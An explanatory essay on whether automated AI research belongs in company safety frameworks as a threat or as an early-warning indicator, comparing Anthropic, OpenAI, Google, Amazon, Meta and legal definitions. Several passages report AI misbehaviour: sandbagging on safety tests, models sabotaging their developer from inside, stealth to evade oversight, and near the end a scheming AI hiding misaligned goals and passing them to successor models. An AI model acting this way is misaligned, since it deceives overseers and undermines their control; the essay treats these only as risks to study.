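# Automated AI research: threat model or early-warning indicator?

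## What threat models, capability thresholds and early-warning indicators are

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the precautions it will take when a model has one. Most of these frameworks cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most also cover automated AI research, which means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Companies usually call this "AI R&D" or "AI self-improvement".

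Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can do much of an AI researcher's work. That work, such as debugging a program, doesn't directly kill anyone, and the company's own staff want the model to do it. The ability may be a danger in itself, like the ability to guide someone through making a weapon. Or it may be a sign that such dangers are closer than the company had assumed, because the models that bring them will now arrive sooner. The dispute is hard to follow without a few terms, most of which come from security work and have fairly exact meanings.

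### What there is to automate

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build the datasets and simulated environments on which models train. Many experiments are small training runs (computations that turn data into a model), done before a company pays for a large one.

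The same report ranks the tasks by how hard they look to automate. Software and hardware engineering looks easiest, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Under partial automation, AI systems do some of these tasks and people do the rest. Under full automation, AI systems run the whole process, including choosing what to study. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, so the phrase can cover anything from a researcher using a coding assistant to a laboratory with no human researchers. Partial automation was already routine at the time of the workshop. One participant from an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

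Researcher uplift is how much more research labour a person supplies with AI help. It can be much smaller than the speedup on a single task. If a researcher spends half the week coding and an AI assistant makes coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate without significant AI help. It will usually be lower than researcher uplift because experiments also have to wait for computing power, which the assistant does not supply.

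### A biological weapon, from actor to damage

A threat model describes how a specific harm comes about, including who or what acts, the steps involved, the event they lead to and the damage it causes. Threat modelling is common in computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies it to the misuse of AI, with the aim of realistically describing the most likely pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each.

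Biological weapons are the usual example of a threat model, and Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives a fairly complete one. The actor has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. Few people have the expertise that a given weapon requires, and fewer still would want to use it. If an AI model could advise as well as a human expert, people who wanted to use the weapon would no longer need that expertise themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the steps into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition of materials, building, release and amplification. The event in this threat model is the release. Karnofsky illustrates the scale of the damage with COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output.

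Even here, a model's ability is distinct from the harm it could lead to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls a model with weapons-relevant capabilities the hazard and the release of a biological agent the event, because the same knowledge is also used in medicine. The risk also depends on factors outside the model. Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on DNA synthesis could keep the risk down whatever models can do.

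Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn such an account into arithmetic. For each pathway,

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. A model can raise any of the three factors. For example, by acting as a patient adviser, it might lead more people to try or help more of them succeed. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the numbers for biology but found too little public evidence to support a figure. Biology is the standard example of a clear threat model, yet only its steps are well defined, and the size of the risk remains uncertain.

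A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards or further review are needed. In Karnofsky's example, a model reaches the threshold when its advice gives the novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Under Anthropic's earlier definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reaching the threshold signals that risk has risen under the existing safeguards and that those safeguards need an upgrade. The threat model is supposed to supply the claim about risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) asks developers to justify why a given level of ability makes the threat more likely, for instance because it exceeds what would-be attackers can already get elsewhere.

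Testers can't run the real experiment, which would involve making a weapon, so they use stand-ins. These range from cheap multiple-choice questions about laboratory work to expensive trials in which people work in a laboratory with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that falls between the two. The company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus and compared the help they got from an unreleased version of its Beam model with the help they got from a competitor's model, Kimi K3, without telling them which was which. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the sample had a significant outlier and was small enough that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Reflection treats the result as one piece of evidence about biological risk, not as a measure of real-world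 danger.

### Warning signs and the room they leave

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because it changes before a harm becomes possible. The thing it measures may be harmless. In the biological case, an indicator could be a model's score on questions about failed laboratory procedures. Answering them hurts no one, but a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to help a novice complete the building stage. Intelligence services have long used this method, which they call "indications and warning", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes applying it to AI.

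The safety buffer is the distance between the capability testers have measured and the level at which harm becomes possible. Developers need one because they cannot test continuously, and a model might cross a threshold between one round of tests and the next. For this reason, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" a little before each critical level. Shah and colleagues mention measuring the buffer in months or in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

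A buffer is easier to state with a graded score than with a pass-or-fail result. A 2024 example protocol from the testing organisation ARC Evals, now called METR, sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. Adding up a model's success rates across the levels gives a score L, which 4^L / 60 converts into hours. A model that always succeeds at level 0, then manages 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels and nothing beyond, gets L = 3.34, or about 1.7 hours. ARC Evals thought that a model below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold, and this fourfold allowance is the buffer. ARC Evals offered the protocol only as a conservative early warning, and advised developers who hit a worrying score to pause and build better tests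 before paying for costly protections.

All of this assumes that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a single improvement might produce the harmless precursor and the dangerous ability together. There would then be no buffer, however carefully anyone had measured it.

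Indicators also differ in whether they move before the change of interest (leading) or after it (lagging). Toner and colleagues class benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as potential leading indicators of automated AI research, because a model has an ability before a company puts it to use. Information from inside companies, such as whom they hire and how fast their training methods improve, is a lagging indicator. The same indicator can lag one event and lead another. For example, a measured jump in the pace of AI progress is a lagging indicator of automation, but it could be a leading indicator of a biological weapons threat if the faster progress has yet to produce a model that can advise on such weapons.

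### Where a category error might lie

A category error, or category mistake, puts a thing in a category it cannot belong to, as in "The number two is blue". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term, thought that exposing such errors could dissolve old puzzles about the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, nobody has found a satisfactory definition, and philosophers mostly recognise the error by its resemblance to the standard examples.

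One could object that the frameworks put a rate of change on a list of harms, as if an insurer listed "things happening faster" alongside fire, flood and theft. Automated AI research fits badly into the form that suits the biological case. The actor is a company's own staff, or its models, doing ordinary work. The step is that research speeds up, and the event is a better model. The damage depends on what the better model then does or helps someone do, so describing it requires another threat model, such as the one about the novice and the virus.

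Anterola and colleagues say that automated AI research "is not tied to one particular harm pathway". They use expected harm for biology and cyberattacks, but for AI research they ask whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. Google calls the ability to automate AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" for several routes to severe harm.

Still, "category error" in Ryle's sense is too strong, because "Automated AI research is dangerous" makes sense and may be true. Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automation could raise risk: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to deal with what it produces. The second concerns only speed, but the first looks more like the start of a threat model, because the actor could be an AI system with unwanted goals. Automated AI research may still have been put in the wrong category, but that has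 to be argued on the facts.

AI research ability can be both a danger and an early indicator of other abilities, and one test can serve both purposes. Karnofsky treats it as both. He lists it as a danger because models that stand in for top researchers could set off a feedback loop of ever faster progress. He also thinks it is an early indicator of research ability in other fields, since developers are especially likely to train for it and its experiments give quick results. For that reason, he argues, testing for it may deserve priority even for someone who thinks the feedback loop poses no risk.

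Even if one test can serve both purposes, whether a company treats automated AI research as a threat or an early-warning indicator determines what it does with the result. A company that treats the ability as a threat puts safeguards around the ability itself, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and monitoring what the model does inside the company. Google recommends stricter security for a model that can fully automate AI research than for one that helps with biological weapons. A company that treats the ability as an indicator would test more often for biological and cyber abilities, and bring forward the protections it had planned against them.

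Whether automated AI research is treated as a threat or an indicator also changes what counts as evidence of safety. For biological misuse, Shah and colleagues describe two arguments a developer can make: that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and the safeguards hold when testers attack them. Both arguments carry over to AI research if it is a threat, but not if it is an indicator. A model that is poor at AI research may still be good at virology, so a low score doesn't prove safety, and a high score doesn't call for safeguards against AI research itself. Training a model to refuse research tasks makes it safer if automated AI research is dangerous in its own right, but if it is an indicator, the refusals only prevent it from showing how near other dangers are.

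## How company frameworks and laws classify automated AI research

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. Six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic, which builds coding models) count automated AI research as a threat model or as part of one. Meta mentions it without calling it a threat model. Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not list it, though Naver and xAI do cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down.

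METR lists automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattack as the three most common threat models. It describes what malicious actors would do with a model's help in the weapons and cyberattack cases, but initially describes the AI research threat only as a faster pace of AI development. METR then explains that AI abilities, including other dangerous ones, could grow or spread faster than people can oversee them.

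The companies' own definitions vary more than the shared label suggests, and some companies have moved automated AI research from one category to another.

### Anthropic, from self-copying models to a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and five of the updates changed how the company treats automated AI research. The first version had no separate threshold for it. Its closest equivalent was a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and earn the money to keep running. A model that crossed it would have needed stricter safeguards.

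In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, the company tests the model further and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the chosen level of ability called for stricter safeguards. In effect, the company reclassified an ability from a danger to a warning sign. Anyone who wants companies to do the same with automated AI research could fairly cite this as a precedent.

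In the same update, though, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development, and gave two reasons for it. Such systems could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to assess and address new risks. They could also be "an early warning sign" that AI will be able to automate research in other fields. So Anthropic treated automated AI research as both a danger and an indicator from the start. The indicator was fairly narrow, since it concerned research ability in other fields, not how soon a biological or cyber threat would arrive.

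Anthropic also stopped requiring a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. This is a problem for a threshold that also serves as an early warning.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would cross the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is roughly the growth of effective compute.

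In a note on security two months later, Anthropic wrote that the threat models for AI R&D-4 generally involve AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside, which has little to do with speed. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), by February 2026 a model that crossed AI R&D-4 would require the company to set out the risks from models with misaligned goals, meaning goals that their developers did not intend. This account is a threat model, with an actor (the AI system) and a step (sabotage). The ability to do a junior researcher's job is only a marker for the threat, presumably because a model that good would be working throughout the company, with the skill and opportunity to do damage.

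Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but found it "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole framework with version 3.0.

Version 3.0 described the acceleration that Anthropic was worried about as two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either AI abilities improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity.

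### The test in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The threshold is now called "Automated R&D in key domains" and covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, excellent research teams. Key domains are those where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

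For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest in this field and their ability is easier to assess there than elsewhere. It adds that AI research alone could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly".

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- **Substitution.** Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
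- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate, and automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.

The acceleration test also requires the doubling to hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Hiring more people or buying more computing power doesn't count as automation. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

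Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Then

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Yearly gains multiply, so making two years of progress in one year means squaring the yearly gain, from 9 times to 81 times. A gain of 18 times would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (log 18 ÷ log 9), even though 18 is twice 9.

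The comparison with past progress matters most when progress would otherwise be slowing down. If the yearly gain would have dropped from 9 times to 3 times without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, an acceleration factor of 2, because 9 is 3 squared. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed by this route, because progress is no faster than it used to be. It settled this point in version 3.4, reasoning that the trend may well stay level if AI is only making up for a slowdown. The threshold is meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes. Anthropic concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

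Leaving out the slowdown case makes sense if the concern is how much time remains, because other dangers should arrive no sooner than expected if AI is progressing no faster than before. It makes less sense if the concern is that people will understand and control less of the research. AI systems could be doing most of a company's research at an ordinary pace without meeting the acceleration test. Anthropic would then have to rely on the substitution test, which requires that AI could replace every one of its researchers.

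Sabotage now has a separate threshold, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Research ability is no longer part of the definition, although Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside major AI companies, where such systems could tamper with the training of their successors. The threshold for automated research is therefore mostly about speed.

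### OpenAI's criteria and its two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the 2025 wording for cybersecurity the following month, when it was preparing to release its Astra model.

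Each category has a High level and a Critical level. The High level for self-improvement is based on how much a model helps researchers, not on the pace of AI progress. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with what they could do in 2024.

OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research, for which the company gives two signs. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is that new generations of models take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 cut to four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

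OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's acceleration test requires a twofold one. The baselines differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, if automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

Before it tracks a category, OpenAI asks whether the risk meets five criteria:

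- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

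OpenAI puts abilities that don't meet its criteria into "Research Categories". Some still need a better threat model. Others "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. One example is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use.

OpenAI used to group self-improvement with autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long tasks unaided, under the heading "Model Autonomy". In 2025 it split up the group. It began tracking self-improvement separately and moved the other two abilities to the Research Categories because their threat models were too immature. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier, when it downgraded replication and added a threshold for AI research.

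OpenAI's reason was that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", with consequences that could be severe but are hard to predict. This fits poorly with OpenAI's first criterion, which requires a causal pathway to severe harm, because OpenAI describes a pathway to acceleration, followed by harm that it can't specify. OpenAI has a better argument under the last criterion. If new abilities appear faster than the company can examine them, it may not be able to fix a problem before the damage is done.

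### Google's change of category

Google DeepMind has changed how it categorizes machine-learning research more than it has changed the thresholds. The first version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) listed machine-learning research beside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. By September 2025, the framework grouped its thresholds under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It described the danger from machine-learning research in terms of misuse, as the risk that people would use a model to speed up AI progress and so obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

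In April 2026, Google combined the research group with misalignment. It now describes the shared danger as a reduction in society's ability to manage AI risks, whether those risks come from misaligned systems, misuse or wider "structural" causes. Google kept the wording of the two research thresholds but changed its account of what they measure.

A model reaches the "acceleration" level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and if progress is now substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, for about the same total cost. The automation level is a leading indicator of faster AI progress, whereas the acceleration level is a lagging one because it requires that progress has already sped up.

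For AI research, Google also accepts a different kind of evidence, its own records of how much AI is speeding up the work. It can rely on these because it doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does. For biological weapons, it has to allow for outsiders who try much harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model. Google's reasoning is fair, and having these records is an advantage of measuring something the company does every day.

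### Amazon, Magic, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon gives automated AI research its own threshold but defines that threshold by other dangers. In the text METR quotes, a model crosses it when the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models "that will pose severe risk". The risks Amazon names are faster development of enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of cyberattack methods.

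Read literally, this threshold in effect makes the second threat model part of the first. To tell whether a model has crossed it, Amazon has to assess the model's research ability and also predict what the next models could do for someone building a weapon. An AI system that automated all of AI research but produced only models that were harmless in these respects wouldn't qualify.

Magic takes nearly the same position. It calls AI research a threat model and sets the threshold at a dramatic acceleration in effective compute or the replacement of high-level researchers. Its concern is that an AI model that reaches this threshold could help spread or strengthen "other dangerous AI capabilities".

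Microsoft puts automated AI research at the top of a scale of autonomy. A model is rated High if it can do several days' worth of general work unaided, or nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert. It is rated Critical if it can automate all of AI research for a fraction of what human labour costs, greatly speeding it up. In defining Critical, Microsoft names this speedup as the result but doesn't specify whom it would hurt.

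Unlike all of these, Meta treats automated AI research as an "enabling" ability that its testers must allow for when they assess the dangers it does have thresholds for, which are cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat automated AI research as a separate danger or as a sign of how soon other dangers will arrive. If a model could improve itself, or help someone else improve it, a test of the current model would understate what it might soon be able to do, which is a reason to adjust the other measurements upwards. METR describes allowing for this as a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

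### European and American law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research appears under loss of control, as a possible source of that risk rather than a specified risk of its own. The sources listed there include self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models", along with deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

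Companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They must therefore have tiers for loss of control. They seem free to decide whether any of those tiers refers to AI research, as long as they can justify how they measure the risk.

California's SB 53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by the resulting harm. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. METR pairs passages of SB 53 with the company thresholds for weapons and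 cyberattacks, but has none to pair with the thresholds for AI research.

A gradual acceleration of research is hard to describe as a single incident, and it doesn't clearly fit the definition. Still, if a company used AI to build a model that then helped someone make a weapon, the company's development of that model could count as a contribution to the harm. The law would then treat the research as a route to the weapon rather than as a harm in itself, much as Amazon does.

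Similarly, the US National Security Memorandum on AI required the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the building and deployment of other models with cyber, biological, chemical or autonomous malicious abilities.

As a result, one company can have two different lists of risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules. It named cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which match the four systemic risks in the European Code. It did not name self-improvement, which is one of the three Tracked Categories in its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI evidently saw no contradiction in tracking self-improvement for its own purposes while following the law's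 categories in its legal document.

The table below compares the definitions. The entries for Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Meta and the two sets of legal rules follow METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company or law | Category for automated AI research | What crosses the threshold | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One of several key research domains | AI could replace all its researchers within a factor of 5 of a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly through automation | Threats to international security, a disrupted balance of power, other threats developing quickly |
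| OpenAI, High | Tracked Category | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant | None directly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Tracked Category | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Risks that outrun oversight, including risks to human control |
| Google, April 2026 | Joint category with misalignment | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team | Society less able to manage AI risks |
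| Amazon | Separate threshold | Full automation of the development of models that pose severe risk | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Magic | Threat model | Dramatic acceleration, or replacement of high-level researchers | Spread or strengthening of other dangerous abilities |
| Microsoft | Top level of a scale of autonomy | Full automation at a fraction of labour costs | Much faster AI research |
| Meta | Enabling ability | No separate threshold | Cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons |
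| EU Code of Practice | Possible source of loss of control | Signatories define their own tiers | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model |
| California's SB 53 | No matching category | None specified | Mass casualties or property damage from a single incident |

### Both readings in one framework

OpenAI attaches a "risk of severe harm" to each of its levels. For the High level in biology, the risk is that terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents become more likely and more frequent. For the High level in self-improvement, OpenAI writes that the milestone "suggests AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate". It adds that by this point it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for the Critical level. Since nobody comes to harm at the High level in self-improvement, it is effectively an early-warning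 indicator for a higher level of the same ability, though OpenAI doesn't call it one.

OpenAI warns that at the Critical level, new risks could emerge faster than the company can identify and reduce them, and people could lose control of the AI system. It therefore treats AI research ability as an indicator that becomes a threat as models get better at it. Someone could accept the High level as a sensible warning and still doubt that the Critical level describes a separate harm.

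Anthropic also uses its threshold for automated research as an indicator of how advanced a model is overall. It calls any model that crosses the threshold "highly capable", and uses this label in its policy to decide when outside experts must review a heavily redacted risk report and when its promises about matching or waiting for competitors apply. Those rules concern catastrophic risks in general, including biological weapons.

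But Anthropic's definition also includes a harm that its other thresholds leave out. A country or company that automated research in robotics or energy could upset the global balance of power even if nobody built a biological weapon and no AI system disobeyed an instruction. This harm comes from the speed of research itself, or at least from one group being faster than others. It would apply to AI research too, although Anthropic doesn't explain how.

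Google's framework also treats automated AI research as both an indicator and a threat, but in a different way. Below its two research levels is a level for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to understand the setting in which it is running. Google thinks that risks from misalignment may begin there, and that risks from misalignment, misuse and structural causes may become severe at the research levels. A model's skill at AI research therefore shows how far along it is on a scale of other dangers. But Google also worries that anyone with a fully automated AI researcher and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities "much more powerful" than any of the others on its list, which would create a new danger.

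The companies list automated AI research as a danger, but they mix the two readings so freely that this is weak evidence of a separate threat. Amazon lists it but names only harms that its other thresholds already cover. A harm that the other entries miss would be better evidence, and the frameworks contain some candidates: the loss of human control in OpenAI's, the shift in the balance of power in Anthropic's, and abilities beyond the existing list in Google's.

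## The case for treating automated AI research as a threat model

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks the ability to speed up AI progress is among the most dangerous an AI system could have. He argued this in a rough Forethought research note in March 2025, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, and asked companies to add a threshold for this ability to their safety frameworks.

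### A threefold speedup and the signs before it

Davidson's danger threshold is an AI system that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress covers the improvements that don't require more computing power, such as better algorithms, training data and prompts. One way to track it is by how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Davidson's example is a company that has been halving this requirement every 12 months. At triple the pace, it would halve the requirement every four months, so its efficiency gain over a year would be

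usual pace: 2 times

triple pace: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times.

Davidson compares the eightfold gain to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year with no extra training compute. The starting point would be much more worrying than GPT-3.5, though, because a model that could triple the pace of progress would probably have to automate over three-quarters of the tasks in AI research. He also thinks progress could speed up further soon afterwards.

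These are reasons to think a threefold speedup would be large and hard to stop, but none of them involves a harm that happens at three times the pace but not at two or five. The number is a judgement about when a company would start to lose control of events, and Davidson acknowledges how tentative it is.

Davidson proposes two warning signs. One is that the pace of software progress has already doubled and AI is a plausible cause. He counts the pace as doubled if a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in 18 months or less. The company in his example would have cut its training requirements eightfold in 18 months, compared with about 2.8 times normally. Davidson wants companies to check every two months. He uses three years' worth of progress so that a lucky run of discoveries is less likely to trigger the warning, but if AI is very probably the cause, he would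 accept one year's worth in six months.

A doubled pace gives no useful warning if progress jumps almost straight from normal to triple. The other sign is therefore that a model can do many AI research tasks unaided when tested. The test only has to rule out a large speedup, not predict its exact size. For instance, a company might argue that a model that can't do five out of ten chosen tasks could add 50% to the pace of progress, but not much more. If either sign appears, Davidson wants the company to pause development unless it already has strong protections.

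In this scheme, automated AI research is the danger, and the doubled pace and the task test are its early-warning indicators, much as a score on laboratory questions is an indicator for a biological weapon. Davidson adds that many of the same protections may be necessary even if the pace of progress doubles for reasons unrelated to AI, so at least part of his concern is the pace itself.

Davidson's threefold threshold is closer to Anthropic's twofold one than it looks, because he counts only software progress and Anthropic counts AI progress overall. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year's gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, where one of the 3s is the gain in software efficiency. Tripling the software pace alone raises that efficiency gain to 27 times and the year's total gain to 3 × 27 = 81 times, which equals two normal years' progress (9 × 9). On those figures, a company would reach both thresholds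 at the same time. Davidson's warning sign would come earlier, when the year's total gain was 3 × 9 = 27 times and overall progress was 1.5 times its normal rate.

By November 2026, Anthropic may have been close to the warning sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaigning statement, cites a METR report as evidence that automation had nearly doubled the speed of AI development at Anthropic. It also quotes Anthropic's filing to go public, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. The METR figure confirms this only if it measures software progress against something like Davidson's 2020–23 baseline. If it does, his advice to Anthropic would be to put the protections in place or prepare to pause.

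### Speed at the wrong moment

Davidson's argument depends on when the speedup would come. Companies ought to slow down as their systems approach extreme abilities, but that is also when the systems would be best at speeding up research. He thinks some of the worst risks may arise only after this point, from AI far better than human experts at hacking, persuasion or strategy. In an interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he called this the period "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously".

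He also describes two brakes on competition that exist because AI progress relies on computing power. A company that wants a much better model often has to wait for new chips, or for investors to pay for more of them. And because rivals can roughly estimate how much computing power the company has, they can rule out that it has secretly raced ahead. Very fast progress from software alone would remove both brakes. Companies might then cut corners for fear of falling behind a rival, perhaps even one that hadn't sped up at all.

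Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They consider a speedup so large that years of AI progress take months or less. It would come from the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes, in which better AI systems in effect enlarge the research staff that builds the next ones. The leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems.

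Society's defences would not all speed up to match. Chan and colleagues think that defence might keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine against it, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same problem for institutions. Workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and governments under pressure might rush into restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

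All of this assumes a big speedup. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research effort would not by itself bring enormous progress, because chips and energy are scarce. Davidson agreed that limited computing power was the strongest objection to his scenario. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. If the sceptics are right, the argument from speed is much weaker, but people could still lose control of the research by handing it over to AI systems.

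### When AI systems do the research

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes automated AI research as a leading threat model for loss of control. In this scenario, a company uses a capable AI system for its research without realising that the system has misaligned goals. The system hides those goals and passes them on to the models it helps to build. The later models are more capable, and the company eventually loses control of them.

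Like the biological example, this account has an actor, a series of steps and an event. It requires an AI system that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, but it doesn't require a terrorist or a weapon. Apollo Research assumes such a system and argues only that a company could plausibly deploy one unknowingly, since a schemer would try to avoid detection.

Davidson calls the step from one model to the next "poisoning", and he thinks the threat begins well before AI significantly speeds up progress. At first, the threat depends on how much of the work AI systems do. Faster progress makes the poisoning harder to catch.

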